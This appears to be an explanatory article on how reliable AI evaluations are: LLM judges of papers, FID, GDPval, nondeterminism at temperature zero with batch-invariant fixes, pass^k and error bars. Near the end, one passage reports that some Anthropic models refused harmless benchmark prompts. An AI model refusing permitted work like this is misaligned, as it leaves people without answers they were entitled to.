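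Giving a paper the same score ten times in a row is a demanding standard. A model that gave a paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would do so ten times in a row in about 57% of cases (0.945¹⁰). Most of the changes were also small, with all ten scores within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. A one-point change can still determine whether a paper near the acceptance line is accepted.

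Human reviewers are inconsistent too. In a 2021 experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, two committees independently reviewed the same papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Guo analyzed 36,464 ICLR submissions with three human reviews each. One reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

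A model can be consistent without being a good judge, since one that gave every paper a 2 would pass the Auckland test perfectly. In Guo's main sample, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of 24 papers a 2. Guo also gave them papers that had won awards at major conferences. Of the 40 they did not recognise, they rated 34 a 1 or a 2.

The same models did better when Guo asked them to place each paper on a scale from 0, the weakest submission, to 100, the strongest. On 119 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol's placements had a correlation of 0.31 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.14 for a third human. The difference could be due to chance, because its 95% interval, from −0.04 to +0.37, includes zero. Even the two Opus versions that disagreed so much about acceptance ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers.

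Averaging several runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct a judge's general leniency or severity. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model that rated papers from their abstracts. They averaged up to five runs per paper and counted a score of 6 or more as an acceptance. Kappa stayed at about 0.05 however many runs they averaged, because the scores were still so high that the model rejected too few papers.

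Using a panel of different models may add less than it appears to. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared the individual points that AI and human reviewers raised about Nature-family papers. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of their points, and pairs of humans on 3.1%. If models share blind spots, agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are right.

Model judges may still do better than people at some kinds of assessment. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts whose work editors and authors considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct. But this finding is about the quality of written reviews, and a useful review can still end in an unreliable score.

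### An earlier substitute for images

Researchers who build image generators faced the lack of reference answers earlier. In 2017, Heusel and colleagues proposed comparing a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. Their measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), uses an image classifier called Inception to turn each image into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe its visual features. It then compares the averages of these numbers and how they vary in the two sets, and a lower distance is better.

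With only one feature per image, the formula is

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two sets and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, which measure how widely the images vary. Suppose the feature is brightness. Real photographs average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and generated ones average 110 with a standard deviation of 15. The distance is 10² + 5², or 125.

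FID cannot measure the quality of a single image, because one image has no spread. In the example, the standard deviation of a single image would be 0, so even an excellent photograph of exactly average brightness would get a distance of 20², or 400. An equally good photograph taken in bright sunshine, with a brightness of 130, would get 30² + 20², or 1,300. FID also does not measure whether a picture matches the user's request. A generator that produced a cat for every dog request and a dog for every cat request could still have a distance of zero.

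Research papers on image generation still report FID in 2025 and 2026. Developers of products that generate images from written requests rely more on people who choose between two unlabelled images, much as in GDPval, and on models that check whether an image contains what the user asked for.

### Whether GDPval measures professional skill

Wallach and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that better graders would leave a deeper problem unsolved. They say AI researchers often go straight from a broad idea, such as intelligence or fairness, to a test. When people later disagree about a score, it is hard to tell whether they dispute the meaning of the idea or the way the test measures it. Wallach and colleagues recommend a procedure from the social sciences, in which researchers first write down exactly what they mean by the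 idea, then design a test that fits this definition, and only then collect scores.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) report a review by 29 experts of the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks tested an ability with a vague or disputed definition, and only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Concern about construct validity is old in language research. Dhar and colleagues reviewed 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and found repeated complaints about unclear concepts and overly broad readings of benchmark results.

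GDPval's stated scope excludes manual labour, work that depends on talking to other people and tasks that require a company's private software. Its coverage of office work depends on how finely one divides a job. The 220 published tasks involve 26 of the 41 broad work activities in the government database, but only 208 of its 1,470 specific occupational tasks.

The requests in GDPval are also unusually complete. Experts rated 89% of them as well specified, whereas a real employee often has to find out what the client wants. When OpenAI shortened the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A high GDPval score is therefore stronger evidence that a model can carry out a well-described office task than that it can do the whole job.

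The meaning of "better" work is less clear, because experts could consider style, layout and relevance as well as correctness, and each decided how much these mattered. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 14% of comparisons on plain text, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint slides, while GPT-5 won 22% on plain text. Different file types also involve different tasks, so layout may not account for the whole difference.

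OpenAI's own experiment shows more directly that presentation affects the result. The team gave GPT-5 general instructions to check its files for layout faults and avoid wordiness, and also had it produce four attempts and choose the best. The instructions removed black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs and raised its win rate by five percentage points. The experts were right to notice the squares, since a client would care about them. But the five-point gain is little evidence that GPT-5 knew any more law or accounting.

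A detailed rubric could score accuracy and layout separately. It could also make verdicts on individual points steadier, but the overall grade may still be unstable. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, had two model judges apply detailed rubrics to the same work four times. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual points, at 94.9% and 92.7% on the two rubrics, compared with 89.7% and 87.6% for GPT-6 Astra. But Opus 5.5 gave the same overall grade all four times to only 57.7% of submissions, compared with 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

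The difference arose because Opus 5.5 more often reversed its verdict on points that decided whether a submission passed. If passing requires ten points and a judge repeats its verdict on each 95% of the time, it will repeat all ten only about 60% of the time. A rubric's author must also decide how much each quality counts. On GDPval, a rubric would favour GPT-5 if it gave more weight to accuracy and Claude if it gave more weight to appearance. Writing the rubric therefore requires the definition that Wallach and colleagues say is often missing.

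The case for relative judgements is that many decisions do not require such a definition. A manager who wants to know whether to try a model on a task may only need to know how often its work will be good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time this would save. A professional takes 404 minutes to do an average task alone. Reviewing a model's attempt takes 109 minutes, and GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes to produce one. If the professional uses the attempt when it wins and otherwise does the task from scratch, the expected time at a 39% win rate is

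4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes.

That is 1.12 times as fast as working alone, although GPT-5 produced its attempt about 90 times as fast as the professional. The method saves time if the win rate is above about 28%. Even the lower figure of 33%, which allowed for experts' mistakes, is above that, so the disagreement between experts matters little for this decision.

The same disagreement could easily change the result of a closer comparison, such as one between models at 48% and 46%. The time estimate also leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewing professional fails to catch. The experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losses to be catastrophic, so if it lost 61% of its comparisons, nearly 2% of all its deliverables were catastrophic failures. A law firm or hospital would need to know how many of these failures its own staff would notice, which GDPval did not test.

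## One prompt sent a thousand times with randomness switched off

At temperature zero, a language model takes the highest-scoring token at every step, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Horace He tested this for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

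All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. Those eight responses can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split again later.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Python, a common programming language, normally keeps about 16 significant digits. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ gives a number with 22 digits, which the computer rounds back to 10²⁰, so the 0.1 disappears. The same three numbers can therefore give two different totals:

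(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Language models often run in a coarser format called BF16, which uses 16 bits per number and keeps only two or three significant digits, so the problem also affects numbers of ordinary size. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

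### How other users change the sum

A company that runs a model for many users processes their requests in batches. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, has many cores that would sit idle if it handled one request at a time. Requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so its size keeps changing.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how batch size can affect a sum of four numbers on a chip with two cores. With one request, the software splits the sum so that both cores have work. One core adds a + b, the other adds c + d, and the total is (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, both cores are busy without splitting, so each core handles whole requests and adds the numbers in order, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. The number of requests changes the order of addition, even though the other users' text never enters the sum.

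The difference is usually too small to change the next token unless two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so at temperature zero the software chose a different word each time.

Every new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single changed token can alter the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 chatbot requests through a Llama model one at a time, then again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

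### Why finishing order does not explain it

A common explanation, and roughly the one Yuan and colleagues give, is that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results to the total as they finish. GPU programs can work this way, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model usually generates text without any such operation.

The company also multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. The results were identical to the last bit, even though many cores worked on them at once. A server that receives exactly the same batch of requests should also return identical answers. Users see variation because they can't control how many other people are using the server. Running the model on ordinary processors instead of GPUs would not remove this cause.

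Outputs can also vary when a prompt is the only request in the batch. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, repeatedly sent one prompt on its own to a smaller Qwen model on an NVIDIA H100 chip. With one serving method, four runs gave two different texts. At the 280th token, a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put a different token first. In the BF16 number format, neighbouring values of that size are 0.125 apart, so this was the smallest change possible.

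The variation stopped when the team switched off NVIDIA's default routine for attention, the part of the calculation that draws on earlier tokens. The team did not establish what in the routine caused the variation, so finishing order may have contributed.

### Fixing the order

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, which engineers call making the calculation batch-invariant. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the model's three kinds of operation that involve long sums this way: matrix multiplication, attention and a step that rescales numbers between layers.

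Attention was the hardest of the three operations to rewrite. The calculation runs over all the earlier tokens, and the software normally divides it into as many parts as it needs to keep the cores busy. It might divide 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 one time and two parts of 500 the next. The new version fixes the size of the parts instead of their number, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With all three operations rewritten, the 1,000 Feynman texts were identical.

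The fixed order makes the software slower, because it can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work. The company measured this on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights and 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each. Standard vLLM, a widely used free program for running language models, took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention routine reduced that to 42, which is 62% longer than the standard program. The company had not put much effort into making the batch-invariant version faster.

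### Later versions and their cost

SGLang, another free program for running models, added a deterministic mode the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34%. In tests of 50 trials each, the standard mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in each test. LMSYS still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. vLLM now also has a batch-invariant mode, and its *Batch Invariance* documentation page lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips.

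The slowdown depends heavily on the workload. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode cut tokens generated per second by 24% to 36% in one set of tests. In another, ten ordinary requests shared a server with one that needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower calculations, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with vLLM's mode. By contrast, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's report on its model, describes batch-invariant calculations in both training and use with "minimal performance overhead".

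Other teams keep the fast calculations and control the batches instead. The CoRun system processes each prompt separately, then generates text in batches that always have 256 places, filling any empty ones with dummy tokens. It was 15% to 324% faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode on large models, but it wastes most of its computation when few people use the server. Gond and colleagues generate tokens at full speed, recheck them in groups of fixed size and redo any that differ. Their method produced 911 tokens per second in the eleven-request test, close to the original 931.

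Qi and colleagues reduced the slowdown further by fixing the batch's arrangement only as much as needed for the request that requires a repeatable answer. One version of their method took less than 1% longer than ordinary batching in the same software. *Detent* (2026) keeps batch-invariant calculations but stops the batch from affecting which of them the software selects.

These modes don't work equally well on every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' token scores bit for bit. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every test. On a 4-billion-weight Gemma model, both vLLM's and SGLang's special modes produced mismatches in every kind of test. In one configuration, scores matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches with vLLM's mode, up from 70 with the standard mode.

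This test is stricter than comparing texts because scores can differ long before the text does, so a mismatch doesn't mean that a user would have seen a different answer. Still, a mode that works on one model may fail on another. Qin and colleagues built their own system, also called Vosti, and used software to check a proof that the batch cannot affect the scores. The system passed all 5,488 comparisons but was slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

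All these tools are for people who run a model themselves. Hosted services, which run a model for customers over the internet, rarely if ever guaranteed identical outputs in 2026. Some let users set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but Hydari and Iqbal (2026) note in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial from July, that a seed usually cannot remove variation caused by batches and rounding on such a service.

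OpenAI offered a seed setting but promised only "mostly consistent" behaviour, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), which cites OpenAI's 2024 documentation. Even a provider with batch-invariant software could change a customer's results by updating the model or moving it to different chips.

### How much scores change

Changing the other requests in a batch barely affects most token probabilities. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran test questions through four models with 8 to 12 billion weights, 50 times in each configuration, while varying the other requests in the batch. They recorded the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at every step until the texts diverged. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

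The large variations occurred where a token's probability was between about 10% and 90%. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives the same change in score a larger effect in the middle of the range than at the ends. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the temperature is 1. If their scores are equal, raising one by 0.125 lifts its probability from 50% to 53.1%. If that token is 6 points ahead, the same rise only lifts its probability from 99.75% to 99.78%.

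At temperature zero, even a large change in probability has no effect unless it puts a different token first. A token that falls from 80% to 75% is still chosen. The text can change only where the top tokens are nearly tied, which is uncommon because many tokens complete a word or a fixed phrase and have almost no likely alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues found large changes in scores even at temperature zero. They tested four models on 12 set-ups, which differed in batch size and in the type and number of GPUs. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. On the 30 problems of AIME'24, a mathematics competition, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across the set-ups. The other three models had standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.6 points.

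Both findings can be true because a longer answer has more places where two tokens are almost equally likely and rounding can change which one the model picks. If rounding changed one token in 2,000, a 100-token answer would stay the same 95% of the time, but a 10,000-token answer would stay the same less than 1% of the time. Fu and colleagues found similar variation in token probabilities across models, and suggest that differences in stability come from answer length and how often tokens are almost equally likely.

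Different text often leads to the same result. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the DeepSeek model's text diverged on more than 90% of the problems, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Qi and colleagues found that, with ordinary batching, changing the other requests in the batch left the full text the same in 53% of their comparisons. But in a separate test where a model wrote instructions for another program, only two of 188 instructions changed.

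The number of questions also makes a big difference. One AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for a problem in MATH500. If a model had an even chance of solving each of n problems, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its score would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n).

Tossing a coin for every problem would produce scores with a standard deviation of 9.1 points on a 30-problem test and 2.2 points on a 500-problem test. The DeepSeek model's 9.2 points on AIME'24, which has 30 problems, is about the same as the coin-toss figure. The 9.2 comes from only 12 set-ups, and its margin of error is about 2 points by a standard formula that Fu and colleagues use for their own data.

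On a large test, changes in individual answers mostly cancel out. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperatures of 0.3 to 1.0, so the variation came mainly from random draws. At a temperature of 0.7, a Llama model with 8 billion weights gave the same answer at least nine times on only 25% of the questions, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of just 0.5 points. A 70-billion-weight Llama model gave consistent answers to 96% of the questions at the same temperature.

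Zhao and colleagues cite a far larger effect from work by Berk Atıl and colleagues, who found a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst results available from repeated runs. These appear to be composite results, made by picking the most or least favourable answer to each question from any run. Such a gap can arise even if every run gets a similar score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly and takes a test ten times. Each run would score about 50%, but picking the best answers would give 99.9% and the worst 0.1%.

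On a small test, rounding alone could therefore explain a lead of several points in a single temperature-zero run. Averaging over many answers reduces this variation. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME'24 problem at a temperature of 0.7, the DeepSeek model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 points across six set-ups.

More precise arithmetic also makes differences between runs rarer. With 32 bits per number, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME'24 was the same in all 12 set-ups, and only 2.2% of its MATH500 answers diverged. Using 32 bits doubles the memory and time the model needs. Yuan and colleagues reduced the memory by about a third by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each calculation. Unlike batch-invariant software, higher precision doesn't eliminate all differences, but it also helps when the GPUs are different.

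### A repeatable answer can still be wrong or unusual

Fixing the order of addition doesn't make an answer correct. A test of repeatability would not detect a programming error that affects every run in the same way. Qin and colleagues therefore say that their definition of determinism does not require the scores to be those the model should produce.

A repeatable answer also isn't necessarily typical. Suppose a medical chatbot assigns a probability of 51% to a safe dose and 49% to a dangerous one. At temperature zero, with a fixed order of addition, a tester would see the safe dose every time, but patients using it at temperature 1 would see the dangerous dose almost half the time.

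Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that identical outputs should not be the default goal. They distinguish identical outputs from a stable distribution, in which each kind of answer keeps the same frequency, and from stable meaning, in which the wording may vary but the substance does not. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are different outputs, but most people who asked about Feynman would accept either. Joshi and colleagues also warn that a single fixed output per prompt can hide rare but dangerous outputs.

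Their warning is a good reason to test a prompt more than once, which testers can still do with repeatable software. SGLang's deterministic mode also works above temperature zero, where it accepts a separate seed for each request. A tester could ask about the dose 1,000 times with 1,000 different seeds, count the dangerous answers and publish the seeds. Someone with the same model, software and chips could then reproduce all 1,000 answers.

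## Easy questions that must be answered correctly every time

A tester can repeat a prompt and count how often a model answers it correctly. People expect a near-perfect record on easy questions, especially from software that runs without anyone checking each answer. A team led from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested whether models meet this standard with *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark of 544 simple prompts. One shows a picture and asks how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. People typically took about a minute to answer visual questions like these.

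The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on single runs. Their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to answer four related prompts correctly, four times each.

### Choosing the questions

The team started from widely shared social-media posts about language models' elementary mistakes and listed 23 basic skills, such as counting objects and sorting lists. It then wrote new prompts for each skill and tried each prompt four times on five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It kept a prompt only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and reviewers agreed that the task was easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a leading model look absurd if it failed. This produced 321 "seed" prompts.

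For each seed, the team wrote four variants that changed details such as names or the layout of a picture but tested the same skill at the same difficulty, though the correct answer could change. At least one of seven models also had to answer each variant incorrectly. The team could not find four such variants for six of the seeds, which left 315 families of five prompts.

Four people then tried each seed without calculators, web search or AI. The team dropped 64 families because fewer than three people solved the seed. It dropped another 115 after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. The team then cut one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, leaving four prompts in each.

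Each of the 18 models attempted every prompt six times, without tools. The team kept each provider's default settings for randomness, such as temperature. The main scores come from the highest reasoning effort tested for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the models' answers with the reference answers.

### At least once or every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, suits programming, where software can test several attempts and pick one that works. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, because a model gets only one attempt at each customer's request.

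If a model succeeds in c out of n runs, the estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. The first subtracts the share that contain only failures. A benchmark then averages these figures over its tasks.

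Suppose a model succeeds in nine out of ten runs and k is 4. Of the 210 ways to choose four of the ten runs, 126 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 126/210, or 60%. Because only one run failed, every group of four includes at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%.

Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, which gives 0.9⁴, or 66%, is simpler but overestimates pass^k on average. For example, a model that succeeds half the time has a true pass^2 of 25%. In two runs, it will succeed zero, one or two times with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Squaring the observed success rate gives 0%, 25% or 100% respectively, an average of 37.5%. The formula gives 100% after two successes and 0% otherwise, which averages to the correct 25%.

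Both formulas require that earlier runs not affect later ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If a model cancels a customer's flight in the first run, the tester must restore the booking before the second.

In the original τ-bench test, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If the model had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been even lower, at about 2% (0.61⁸), so it must have almost always completed some tasks and usually failed others. An average pass^k does not show which tasks these were. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) addresses this limitation by comparing results task by task.

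### Sixteen correct answers

Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure, family pass^4, multiplies the pass^4 estimates for the four prompts in a family:

family pass^4 = C(c₁, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₂, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₃, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₄, 4)/C(6, 4)

Here c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of correct answers on the four prompts, each run six times. The result estimates the chance that 16 answers, four on each prompt, are all correct. Six correct runs on a prompt contribute a factor of 1, five contribute 1/3, four contribute 1/15, and three or fewer contribute 0. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 runs right therefore scores 33% on that family.

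If each run independently had a 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed with probability 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The five best models averaged 85.8%, so their failures must have been concentrated in certain families. Ten failures in the same family lower only one family's score, instead of the ten they would lower if each fell in a different family.

If every run had the same 97% chance of success, all four runs on a prompt would succeed 88.5% of the time. The five models averaged 95.5%, so a model that failed a prompt once was likely to fail it again. If the four prompts in a family then failed independently of one another, a model would pass all four about 83% of the time (0.955⁴). Repeated failure on the same prompts therefore accounts for most of the gap, from 61% to 83%. Only the last three points or so come from a model failing several prompts in the same family.

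GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was extremely consistent. It scored 97.8% on single runs and 97.5% on four out of four. It failed 73 of its 3,264 runs, and its scores imply that most of these failures came from about 11 prompts that it got wrong every time or nearly every time, so asking it again would rarely help. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18, was far less consistent: it had an 83.6% chance of solving a prompt at least once in four runs and a 52.6% chance of solving it all four times.

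Different models also tended to fail the same prompts. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three prompts in that family produced 11 failures altogether.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they solved nearly every family at least once in 16 runs. This is weak evidence, because one correct answer to one of the four prompts is enough, so a model could always fail the other three and still score 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% despite the prompts it almost never solved. Across the 18 models, the team found that about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes solved.

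### What the models got wrong

Claude Fable 5.2 classified the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to errors in visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. The labels are approximate because Fable 5.2 was also one of the models tested, but Gemini 4 Carbon assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

When a model failed a prompt, its answer was close 40% of the time, either off by one or wrong in a single element. Sixteen percent of failures involved hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. Some other failures did not involve images. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the team had changed.

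Longer reasoning helped much more with text than with images. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its family pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the visual questions (84%) and least accurate on the mathematical ones (76%) across the 315 original seeds.

A few failures were refusals, all by Anthropic's models. Refusals affect scores disproportionately because a single one is enough to fail a run of 16. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%. The team counted them as failures because the prompts were harmless.

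### How to read an error bar

An error bar shows how far a measured score could plausibly be from the score that unlimited testing would give. The typical size of that error is the standard error. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the similar questions its makers could have written. If each of n unrelated questions is simply right or wrong and the model's score is s, the standard error is

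√(s(1 − s) / n).

A score of 97.8% on 544 questions has a standard error of 0.63 percentage points, so its 95% interval extends about 1.2 points (1.96 standard errors) in each direction.

Kelly and colleagues report a wider interval of 1.5 points because prompts in the same family are related. They repeatedly drew 136 families at random from the benchmark, allowing the same family to appear more than once, and measured how much the score varied between draws. Ignoring such relationships can make a test look far more precise than it is. Miller found that accounting for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

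Counting repeated runs as separate questions causes the same mistake. Treating GPT-6.2 Astra's 3,264 runs as 3,264 questions would shrink its interval to about 0.5 points, even though the team wrote only 544 prompts.

Family pass^4 has much larger error bars because it averages over only 136 families. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% ± 4.3 points, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9% ± 5.2. If these errors were unrelated, the 95% interval for Astra's lead would be 5.5 ± 6.7 points, so chance alone could explain it.

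But both models answered the same questions, and a set that happens to be hard for one is probably hard for the other. A paired comparison takes this into account by looking at the difference on each question. Its standard error is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin would narrow from 6.7 to 4.8 points, and chance would no longer be a likely explanation for the lead. Even after careful analysis, many rankings remain uncertain. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models on one public leaderboard were not statistically significant.

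### What repeated runs can reduce

A model's score can vary because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder, and because the model might have answered the same questions differently on another run. Two models could both score 50% but differ in how much their answers change between runs. One might always solve the same half of the questions and never solve the rest, so repeating the test would add no information. The other might have an even chance on every question, so averaging many runs would bring its score very close to 50%.

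In general, if x is a model's chance of success on a question, the variance of a single result is

variance between questions + variance between runs = Var(x) + average of x(1 − x).

With K runs on each of n questions, the standard error becomes

√((variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / n).

Repeated runs reduce only the variation between runs, whereas more questions reduce both kinds.

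The published scores for *Humanity's First Exam* show roughly how much of each model's total variance comes from differences between runs of the same prompt. For a prompt with success probability p, the difference between pass@4 and pass^4 is 1 − (1 − p)⁴ − p⁴, which is between 3.5 and 4 times the variance between runs, p(1 − p). GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by only 0.4 points, so variation between runs makes up about 5% of its total variance. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the difference is 31 points and the share is roughly 40%. Running each prompt six times therefore made Astra's average score only slightly more precise, but it showed that the model's failures were persistent.

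Repeated runs can be much more useful for comparing two models. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured the variation between questions and between runs across many benchmarks and pairs of models. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so comparing their results question by question cancels out much of the variation between questions. Most of the remaining variation is usually between runs, which averaging repeated runs reduces. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, pairing the results and averaging repeated runs cut the standard error of a typical difference between models from 6 points to between 1 and 2.

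Repeated runs do not remove variation from other sources, such as the wording of prompts. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the runs from one to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The case against testing at temperature zero

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as an easy way to remove the variation between runs. Some variation may remain even then, because of rounding and changing batches. His main example is a test of true-or-false questions that a model answers with a single token. If the model's chance of success, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, the variance between questions is 1/12. The variance between runs is the average of x(1 − x), which is 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6. The total variance is therefore 1/4.

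At temperature zero, the model always gives the more likely answer, so it always gets a question right if its success probability was above one half and always gets it wrong if it was below. Half the questions now score 1 and the other half 0, which raises the variance between questions to 1/4. The variance between runs falls to zero, but the total variance is the same, and repeating the test can no longer reduce it.

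| Method | Variance per question | Standard error on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One random run | 1/4 | 5.0 points |
| Two random runs | 1/6 | 4.1 points |
| Six random runs | 1/9 | 3.3 points |
| Unlimited random runs | 1/12 | 2.9 points |
| Temperature zero, any number of runs | 1/4 | 5.0 points |

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score. If a model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, its average score at normal temperature is 67%. At temperature zero, it correctly answers every question where that chance is above one half and misses the rest, so it scores 75%.

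Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, show the same shift on real models. The total variation was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it was between runs at 0.8 and between questions at 0.2.

Miller's argument matters most to testers who can run each question several times and want to know how a model would do on other questions of the same kind. With only one run per question, the standard error in the table is 5 points either way. Someone who cares only about a particular list of questions, such as Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are public, can ignore the variation between questions. Miller also makes an exception for studying how a model behaves at temperature zero, which a company would need to do if its product ran at that setting.

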